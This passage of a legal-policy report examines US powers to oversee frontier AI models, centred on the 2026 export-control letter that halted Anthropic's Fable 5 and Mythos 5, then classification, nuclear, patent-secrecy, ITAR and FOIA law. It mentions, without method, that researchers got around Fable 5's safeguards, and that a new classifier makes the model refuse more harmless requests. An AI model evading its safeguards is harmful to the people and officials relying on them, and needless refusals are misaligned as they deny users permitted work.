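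The government took part in testing Fable 5 before the agencies had time to design the voluntary framework. Anthropic's staff, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers worked together for thousands of hours to try to defeat the model's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters, the government then approved the launch. If that is right, passing an informal review gave Anthropic little protection.

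After the launch, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's account of the text.

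The requirement covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could apply for licenses through BIS's ordinary online system. The restriction would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

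Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Because permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, it would have needed proof of citizenship or immigration status from all of them.

The letter thus had a domestic effect that export law could not have produced directly. BIS has no power under ECRA to stop a company in Ohio from using an American model in Ohio. But it could achieve the same result by restricting foreigners, as long as the developer could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones. The letter would have had much less effect on a developer that had already verified its users' identities, because that developer could have kept its American service running.

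### From partial exemption to withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including government agencies.

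Mythos 5 became available again while Fable 5 remained restricted, even though Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards and the dispute had begun over a gap in Fable 5's. Officials could see who would be using Mythos 5, but not who would be using Fable 5, a product open to the public.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Anthropic announced the same day that Fable 5 would return on 1 July, and confirmed on 1 July that access to both models was back. These statements settle disagreements among reports about how and when the restrictions ended. S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal, and some accounts get the intervals between the earlier steps wrong.

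| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign persons; Anthropic shuts it down worldwide | Same |
| 26 June | No change | Licence requirement ends for listed organisations and some foreign employees |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends for everyone |
| 1 July | Public access returns | Anthropic confirms that access has returned |

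This was a full legal withdrawal, but in practice the government kept some influence over Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its 30 June announcement that it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to more of its domestic and international partners, although it no longer needed a licence to supply any of them.

Anthropic had also made concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked the method Amazon had found in more than 99% of cases. The price was that Fable 5 would refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. And the company made several promises about its future conduct:

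- to give designated officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can run their own tests before a broad release;
- to tell the government quickly about significant ways around its safeguards and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work on a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

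Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June also recorded some commitments, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. The government therefore secured a promise of more detailed information than most registers would collect, but only from one company and on terms the two had negotiated under pressure.

### Was the restriction justified?

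David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the letter. According to Rozenshtein's account, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown officials a serious weakness, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and that the letter was a reluctant last resort. Kessler later told Congress that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he denied that a telephone call had prompted the letter.

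Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the letter, objected that the government had given no specific details in writing and only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results. It argued that if a problem this narrow justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new, because no known safeguard is perfect.

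The technical claims come mostly from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but one of them is awkward for the government. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can fail in a way that matters, but someone would still have to explain why this failure mattered.

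More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restriction. Critics also asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This does not prove retaliation, and officials soon pressed OpenAI to limit a release as well. But when the government restricts one company by private letter, without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether it is treating similar models alike.

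Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. (Anthropic has since announced that it is hiring Cuéllar, one of the three authors of the 2023 registry proposal, as its chief global affairs officer.)

### Did the law on emerging technology support the letter?

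Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that section before.

Under the U.S. Code (text on FindLaw), the President must first set up a process in which several departments identify such technologies. The process must include a period for public notice and comment, and must take into account how well export controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. The Commerce Secretary must then control the export of whatever the process identifies, and may begin with interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

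The government's best support is the wording about informing a person, which plainly describes an is-informed letter. But that wording applies to technology that officials have already identified. Read as a whole, the section lets Commerce send a letter while it is still writing the full regulation, though it does not obviously let the department skip identifying the technology.

Commerce could fairly reply that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if the public had to comment first. That argument would be more persuasive if officials had already defined a general category, such as AI models with advanced cyber capabilities, and had then used a letter to apply it quickly to a new product. To define the category, they would have had to say which abilities worried them, and the definition would also have applied to Anthropic's competitors.

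Four members of the House, two from each party, raised this problem on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass that process. They also asked whether models still on sale had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

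Kessler answered only part of this in his July testimony. He said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because letters need not follow the procedure for licences. But the procedure for deciding licence applications is separate from the one for identifying an emerging technology. Even if BIS can send most letters without consulting other departments, it may still have lacked an identified technology to which section 4817 could apply.

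### Did the rule on military intelligence support it?

The other ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*.

Paragraph (a) of section 744.22 applies when an exporter knows that an item is intended for military-intelligence use in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela among them. Paragraph (b) lets BIS require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to that use or diverted to a military-intelligence user in one of those countries. Both paragraphs cover any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it has an entry on the Commerce Control List. This made section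 744.22 attractive for an AI model, which no entry described.

In its analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it considers a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

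A rule about Russia might justify checks on customers in Turkey or Canada because of the risk of diversion. A Russian officer could open an account in another country, or pay somebody there to do it, and a company that does not verify its users would not notice. This reasoning is much harder to extend to a known hospital in Toronto or to Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick's second letter exempted those engineers two weeks later, which suggests that the original requirement was broader than the risk justified.

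The letter's legal ground also did not match the event that prompted it. Anyone who finds a weakness in a model's safeguards can use it, including an American criminal. The letter did not restrict Americans, and it affected them only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

Section 744.22(b) could reasonably have supported a narrower letter, such as one requiring a licence for users in the named countries and for customers whose identity Anthropic could not establish. A narrower letter would still have faced the separate objection that remote use of a model is not an export. Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing on 15 June, before the public knew which provisions Lutnick had cited.

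Harvard Law Review suggests Anthropic might have argued that the EAR did not apply at all, because those regulations exclude widely available software. This argument seems weaker, since Fable 5's many users could read its answers but Anthropic had not let any of them download or pass on the model.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked the court to cancel the directive and forbid its enforcement, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

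Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, and Legion withdrew its suit on 7 July. No judge had ruled on whether access to a model is an export, whether section 4817 requires a technology to be identified first, or how far section 744.22 reaches beyond the countries it names. The government can therefore use the same grounds again, and the next developer to receive a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

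A letter of this kind is hard to test in court because the recipient loses money every day its product is offline, and negotiating with officials is usually quicker than litigating. Once they reach an agreement, there may be nothing left for a court to decide.

### Has voluntary review become licensing?

OpenAI's next release went differently. On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, the company announced that it had shown its new models to the government before launch. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the release as GPT-5.6.

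OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models. Axios reported that the company had also called the government's reviews unsustainable.

The order of 2 June did not require OpenAI to agree, but two weeks earlier the company had seen a competitor's main product become unavailable overnight. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

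That reply is the strongest support for the charge of de facto licensing. Section 3(c) of the order prevents officials from treating that part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence, but it doesn't stop them from using export-control law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. A developer that declines the voluntary review may therefore receive an export-control letter instead.

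Calling this a licensing system can overstate it, because a licensing law would forbid every covered release until an official approved it, whereas most developers could still release most models without asking anyone. The threat also depends on a letter that a court might strike down, and it has little force against a developer that plans to publish its weights, since published weights fall outside the EAR. But for the few companies whose hosted models are near the frontier, the difference is small. They have some reason to think the threat is worse than a licensing requirement, because an ordinary licensing law sets out what an applicant must show, and usually how to appeal, while the order and the letters did neither.

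In 2026 the government obtained something close to licensing for two companies, even though it had no register. Critics of registration had worried that a register would lead to licensing.

Members of both parties were uneasy about this at the July hearing. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

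The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework. The order does not require them to publish it, and the tests for which models it covers are classified, so it is unclear how much of a repeatable procedure now exists. BIS's November rule on chips did not create such a procedure. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS use its temporary 0Y521 category to publish the technical features it was concerned about.

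### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

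This could produce better information about frontier models, since an auditor may find problems that a company has missed or preferred not to mention. But the Accord is a voluntary promise of self-supervision, and it covers only the companies that signed it, all of which the government already knew about. Developers outside the group have no duty to tell officials that they exist.

### What the letter and voluntary review would contribute to a register

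The letter and the review complement each other to some extent. The review lets officials look at a model before release but has no penalties, while the letter has severe penalties but, in Anthropic's case, came after release. Neither has a public threshold by which an unknown developer would know to come forward.

| Requirement | Is-informed letter | Voluntary review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
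| Duty to come forward | No: BIS chooses whom to write to | No, though the threat of a letter gives known developers a reason to take part |
| Public threshold that includes domestic use | No: no public threshold, and only exports are covered in law | No: can include domestic models, but the threshold is classified |
| Notice before deployment | No, unless BIS writes before release | Yes, from developers that take part |
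| Set content | No standard description of the model | No standard description, but officials can test the model itself |
| Confidentiality | Largely, for licence applications | Yes: the order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property |
| Penalties and ban on use | Heavy penalties; no legal ban on use by Americans | None |
| Continuing updates | Only if a licence or a negotiated promise requires them | No general duty |

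## Can secrecy law reach a private AI model, and can it protect what developers disclose?

Unlike export controls, secrecy laws can restrict information even when no foreigner is involved, so they could in principle cover a model used only at home. But the main ones apply only if the government owns or controls the information, if it concerns nuclear technology, or if somebody has described it in a patent application. Confidentiality law is more useful to a registry because it already protects much of what a developer would file.

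### Classified information

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules for classification. An authorised official may classify information only if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can identify or describe. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities of systems. Finally, the information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it.

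This last condition excludes most private AI work. Suppose a U.S. company trains a model with its own money and discovers that the model can plan cyberattacks. The discovery may be dangerous and may fit a category, but officials cannot classify the company's weights, training method or test results, because the company produced them for itself. The order's sanctions cover government staff, contractors, licensees and grantees, so they would not apply to the company either.

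If the Seattle company tests its model under a Pentagon contract, however, it produces the results for the government, and officials may classify them. Officials may also classify the results of tests they run themselves. Under the White House order of June 2026, agencies share their classified assessments of models' cyber capabilities with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never see the full assessment of its own model.

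Classified information stays classified after it is leaked online, so a model trained on leaked documents could also reproduce classified text, even if its developer had no connection with the government.

The order could also apply to entries in a register. The government controls its own copy of any entry a developer files, and could classify that copy if the other conditions are met. Officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something damaging that they do not reveal separately. For example, a table of every company's training computation might show a foreign intelligence service where American development was concentrated, even if a single company's figure would be harmless.

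Classifying the whole register would keep it from journalists, but also from most of its intended users, such as a hospital checking whether its supplier had registered. Officials could avoid this by publishing a list of registered models and classifying only the sensitive entries. The order forbids classifying an entry just to spare a company embarrassment or to restrain competition.

### Nuclear information

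The Atomic Energy Act applies to information whether or not the government owns it. Its category of Restricted Data covers data on nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Information on these subjects is often called "born secret" because its status does not depend on who wrote it. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the Act.

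The Energy Department has applied the category to private research. In 2001 it classified certain information about a laser method of enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems had developed. This is a useful precedent for a privately built AI model, but a general-purpose model is much further from the subject of the Act than a method of enriching uranium.

The Act most clearly applies to a model's outputs. An answer that a chatbot pieced together from public sources could be Restricted Data even if nobody with a security clearance supplied any of it.

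It is less certain whether the weights are also Restricted Data. The government could argue that a file from which people can extract a weapon design contains that design, just as an encrypted document contains its text. But a document has a fixed text, whereas a model may answer one prompt correctly and another incorrectly. A model might also be able to derive a secret from published physics without having stored it anywhere. If the ability to derive a secret counted as containing it, a physicist capable of working out a weapon design would hold Restricted Data before she had done so. The government's case would be stronger if the model had memorised an actual secret document.

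A general training method would not be Restricted Data, because it concerns how to train models, but a test result might be. A report that a model scored 60% on a nuclear examination reveals little, but a marked copy of its answers shows which ones are right.

The Act also lets the government act before a disclosure. Bullock and colleagues note that the Attorney General can ask a court to prohibit conduct that the Energy Department believes will violate the Act. The government used this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The same power could stop the release of a single alarming model, but officials would already have to know that the model existed.

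### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

Developers cannot easily test their models for nuclear secrets on their own. Staff without clearances usually cannot tell whether a model's answer matches classified information, and an official who confirmed a match might disclose the secret by doing so. OpenAI wrote in the December 2024 system card for its o1 model that it had tested the model's nuclear knowledge without classified information or Restricted Data, and that this limited its ability to assess particular steps in weapons development. A fuller evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

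Anthropic has had such an arrangement since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's specialists can question a model and judge its answers in a classified setting. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 that it does not publish the results but uses them to develop safeguards.

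The two organisations announced one such safeguard in August 2025. The agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones about power stations or medicine, for example. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which correctly sorted about 96% of artificial conversations in preliminary tests. Real users may phrase things differently, so the figure is only a first indication of the classifier's accuracy. The arrangement shows that officials can pass on useful guidance without revealing the secrets behind it.

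A registry's entry on a model's nuclear capabilities would therefore probably have two versions. In the public version, the developer could report that officials had tested the model and describe the safeguards added. Only people with clearances would see the detailed findings. Testing depends on the developer's cooperation because the Atomic Energy Act does not impose a general duty to submit AI models for examination.

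### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closer to an inspection system. The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and sends those that match to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold both publication of the application and the grant of a patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

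The law covers inventions in which the government has no stake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* says that some secrecy orders only prohibit export and allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest require the inventor to store the application as classified material and tell nobody about it. Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) says that an inventor who disobeys risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent.

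At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, almost three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a more recent but unofficial total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

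Few of these orders affect private inventors. Nestor finds that the office imposed an average of 15 a year on them from 2020 to 2024, and official figures show none in 2024. Most orders go to government inventors or people working on government contracts, who have some warning that their work is sensitive.

A developer that applied to patent a new training method could receive a secrecy order. Patent law requires an applicant to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so officials might learn more about the method from the application than from a register entry. The application would be much less likely to contain the model's weights. It might include test results to show that the method works, but it would not have to report every dangerous ability of a model trained with it.

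AI developers can avoid a secrecy order simply by not applying for a patent. If they keep a training method as a trade secret, the Patent Office has nothing to screen. Other developers publish before they apply. An American inventor generally has a year after publishing to file an application, and by then foreign readers may have had the details for months. Nestor argues that the patent reform that took effect in 2013 made secrecy orders less effective by widening the exceptions for disclosures before filing.

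The screening list also shows why a secret threshold is hard to comply with. The current version is classified. A 1971 version that became public included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. Nestor points out that the application form refers inventors to a regulation that does not explain what might count as a security threat. A developer would have the same difficulty with a register whose threshold was secret.

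Orders last one year, but agencies can renew them. An inventor may ask the sponsoring agency to lift an order, appeal to the Commerce Secretary, and claim compensation. In 1980 a House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", as Nestor recounts. Two inventors who sued over a secrecy order sponsored by the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Compensation on that scale would offer little protection to a company whose business depended on a training method.

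| Part of a private model | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, unless the government owns or controls them or paid for the work | Unsettled; strongest case if the model memorised Restricted Data | Unlikely, because applications would rarely include them |
| Training method | Only if developed for the government or under its control | No, unless it contains nuclear data | Yes, if a patent application describes it |
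| Evaluation result | Yes, if officials ran the test or commissioned it | Yes, if it reveals Restricted Data | Only if a patent application includes it |
| Output | Only if it repeats classified information or somebody produced it for the government | Yes, if it contains Restricted Data | Only if it discloses an invention under an order |

### When a model writes controlled data

Outputs can also fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department uses to control military items and the "technical data" needed to design, make or operate them. The EAR control comparable "technology" for items with civilian uses.

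Suppose an American company hosts a model, and a user in Turkey persuades it to write a detailed design for a military radar component. The user is the recipient, so he cannot be the exporter. Just Security argues that the company is the exporter, at least when it both developed the model and gave him access. The company decides who may use the model and which requests the model should refuse.

The company would have a weak defense if it argued that it is only a cloud provider. BIS advised in 2011 that a provider is not the exporter of controlled data that its customers store on its servers, but here the company's own model supplied the design in answer to the Turkish user's question. BIS's 2014 opinion on online software also mentioned a possible export of technology, which leaves open treating the company as the exporter.

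Civil liability for export violations is strict, which means the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness. Just Security concludes that a company could be liable for its model's answer even when a user deliberately defeated the safeguards. An agency might still treat the company leniently, particularly if the company had made a serious effort to prevent the answer.

The exceptions for public information would cover many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public sources. Just Security gives three reasons why the exceptions would not cover every answer. A model may combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. The ITAR recognise only certain routes into the public domain, such as libraries and bookshops, while the EAR accept almost any unrestricted publication. And an answer sent to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone may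 use the model.

The task is harder still because the rules depend on the user's nationality and location. A company that could send an answer to a Canadian in Canada without a licence might need one to send the same answer to a South African in the United States, and might be barred from sending it to a Russian in Russia. If an engineer born in Iran has become a Canadian citizen, the EAR treat a release to her as an export to Canada, but the ITAR treat it as an export to every country whose citizenship she has held.

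Specialists can spend hours deciding whether a single document contains controlled data, but a chatbot would have to decide in seconds, without reliably knowing who was asking. Refusing every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would avoid the problem but make the model useless to many engineers and students. Just Security therefore recommends focusing on the most sensitive subjects and considering whether foreign models can produce the same information.

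A company can do more to control how its model is used inside its own laboratory. Employees may use early versions that are more capable than the public model and have fewer safeguards. A foreign employee who elicits controlled data from one could cause a deemed export. Universities and defence companies already manage similar risks through "technology control plans". A laboratory's plan would include logging employees' use of the model, checking who may use it, training staff and auditing the results. The logs would be valuable evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they would normally stay with the company.

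Neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on AI outputs when Just Security's analysis appeared. That analysis comes from the Law Reform Institute, which also ran the tests showing that models could produce such data. It is well informed, but it is not an official position. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not settle the matter.

The ITAR do contain one reporting duty. Anyone who knows, or has reason to know, of a transfer of military technical data to China or another prohibited country must immediately inform the State Department (22 C.F.R. 126.1(e)). A developer that found such a transfer in its logs would probably have to report it. But the duty applies only to specific transfers, and a company that does not check its logs may have nothing to report.

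### The State Department's existing register

The ITAR also require manufacturers of military items to register with the State Department even if they never export anything (22 C.F.R. 122.1), which is unusual among the older laws. A company in Ohio that makes parts for fighter aircraft and sells them only to American customers must still register, renew its registration every year and report certain changes in between.

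AI developers mostly fall outside this register. The Munitions List, which defines which items count as military, does not cover general-purpose models as a class. Businesses that only produce unclassified technical data are also exempt from registering, so a model's ability to write such data would not by itself require its developer to register.

The State Department could try to add frontier models to the U.S. Munitions List. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate military items and require their manufacturers to register. But the ITAR treats software directly related to a military item as technical data. The department would probably have to list the models as military items in their own right or narrow the registration exemption for technical data. It would probably also have to justify treating a product used by schools and shops as a military item.

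Such a listing would require the developer to get a license before sending weights to most foreign recipients or letting many foreign employees work with them. The government treated much commercial encryption software as a military item until 1996, when it moved most of it to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules. Treating AI models as military items would be an extreme way to obtain a list of developers. The register also collects information about companies and the kinds of military items they make, so it would need new questions about training methods and capabilities.

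### A journalist requests a capability report

A confidential registry would need to protect its files from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Suppose a developer called Larch sends BIS a report on its newest model. The report gives the model's size, explains how Larch trained it, and includes unpublished tests showing that it can find serious flaws in banking software. It also reproduces two pages from Larch's public website. A reporter asks BIS for the whole report.

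BIS would have to separate the parts it could release from those it could withhold. The pages from the website are not confidential, so the reporter should get them. Under a 1987 executive order, BIS would normally notify Larch and let it object before releasing anything the company had marked as confidential business information.

For the rest, BIS would probably begin with Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from a person or company. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money individual shops received through the food-stamp programme. Lower courts had required evidence that disclosure would cause a business substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected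 that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Larch's training method easily meets this standard if the company has kept it secret and BIS has promised confidentiality. The Court did not decide whether such a promise is always necessary, so a registry should include a written one. The June 2026 order on voluntary testing calls for nondisclosure terms but creates no rights a developer can enforce in court, so Larch would want those terms in an agreement.

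The cyber tests are a slightly harder case because the reporter could argue that they concern public safety, not commerce. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington held that safety data on artificial eye lenses were commercial because manufacturers needed them to get their products approved. Larch could make a similar argument about tests that affect whether it can sell its model. The argument would be weaker for material with little connection to its business.

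Under another condition, which Congress added in 2016, an agency may generally withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the interests Exemption 4 protects are the submitter's commercial or financial ones. BIS could easily explain how publishing a training method would help Larch's competitors, but it would have more difficulty explaining the harm in confirming that a well-known model was on the register.

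Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. That obligation comes largely from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), which makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. The penalty is dismissal and up to a year in prison. Larch cannot sue under the Act itself, but under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) it could ask a court to block an unlawful release before the reporter received the document.

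### Stronger protection for compulsory reports

Larch could have more protection if BIS had demanded the report in a survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Under section 705(d), Larch would only have to request confidential treatment. Officials could not then publish the report unless the President, or somebody exercising his authority, determined that withholding it was contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully disclosed it could face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

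If Larch had instead attached the report to an export-licence application, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h) would protect it. That provision covers information submitted in connection with licences, requests for classification, reporting requirements and enforcement under the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Secretary may release this information after deciding that doing so is in the national interest. BIS could rely on either provision under Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects, without proving that each paragraph was commercial.

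If Larch submitted a report voluntarily, outside both statutes, its main protections would be Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a formal legal demand to an informal request, even when they are willing to answer. If the Defense Production Act lapsed, the general protections would remain, but it is unclear whether section 705(d) would still protect reports submitted before then.

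### Where confidentiality ends

Congress can usually see more than the reporter can. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. Under 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), the chairman or senior minority member of a committee responsible for the subject may obtain export-control information, including a company's licence application. The committee may not disclose confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Section 705(d) has no comparable procedure, so Larch would be less able to predict what might happen to a report submitted under it.

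Other agencies may also see the report, because a registry would be of little use if BIS could not ask the National Security Agency about a cyber risk or the Energy Department about a nuclear one. When one agency shares information it collected with another, the Paperwork Reduction Act generally applies the same disclosure penalties to the receiving agency's staff (44 U.S.C. 3510). Outside contractors are a bigger gap because the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal employees. An agency that hired a private laboratory to check Larch's results would need to bind the laboratory to confidentiality by contract.

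Sharing with allies is harder. A British official who receives Larch's report is not a US federal employee, and neither the Trade Secrets Act nor section 705(d) gives the US government much control over what he does with it. BIS would first need authority to send him the report. It could seek a finding under the relevant statute that disclosure served the national defence or national interest, but asking Larch's permission would be simpler. An agreement between the two governments could then limit who saw the report and require Britain to resist requests for it under British law.

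These laws restrict disclosure, but none of them prevents BIS from using the report against Larch. An official who reads that the model can find flaws in banking software may still recommend an is-informed letter. The developer most worried about its model's abilities therefore has the most reason to describe them vaguely. A statute creating a registry could reduce this incentive by limiting how officials use routine filings.

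### How the restricting laws compare with a register

| Requirement | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act | ITAR as they stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to come forward | No general duty on AI developers | Only for people who apply for patents | Partly: makers of listed military items and some known transfers |
| Public threshold that includes domestic use | Partly: a subject definition that can cover domestic models, but no model threshold | No: the screening list is classified | Partly: a public list that covers domestic manufacturers, but not frontier models as a class |
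| Notice before deployment | No | Only if a patent application comes first | No general notice about models |
| Set content | No | Detailed description of an invention, but no standard model description | Little: details of the company and its military items |
| Confidentiality | Yes, for Restricted Data | Yes, while an order is in force | Largely |
| Penalties and ban on use | Heavy penalties for unlawful disclosure; no general ban on using a model | Penalties for disclosure; no general ban on using a model | Heavy penalties for unlicensed exports; no ban on customers using an unregistered model |
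| Continuing updates | No | No general duty | Yes, for registered companies |

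## What can consumer-protection, procurement and investment law add?

Besides controlling exports and sensitive information, the federal government protects AI developers' customers, buys their products and screens some of their investors. Each of these roles gives officials a chance to ask about a model, even one that never leaves the country. But a developer that doesn't sell to the government or take foreign investment avoids most of these questions.

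### Questions from the Federal Trade Commission

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act lets the FTC order companies to file annual or special reports on their business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC doesn't have to accuse them of anything, and it can demand answers under oath. It could therefore ask about all four subjects that Hadfield and colleagues wanted in a register, from a model's size to its known capabilities. Unlike the survey power in the Defense Production Act, section 6(b) has no expiry date.

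The FTC has already sent such orders to AI companies. In January 2024 it asked Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about companion chatbots, including how the companies test for harm to children before and after release. The second inquiry sought information closer to what a register would collect, but only about one type of product.

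Both inquiries went to fewer than ten companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs clearance from the White House budget office, after periods for public comment, to put the same questions to ten or more. Few American firms are at the frontier, so the FTC could question most of them every year without clearance. But its orders, like BIS's surveys, would reach only developers it already knew about, and universities and genuine charities mostly fall outside the FTC Act.

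The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains this way. A company that ignores an order faces a fine of several hundred dollars a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default. The FTC can also ask a court to enforce the order, and a large developer would probably take that more seriously than the fine.

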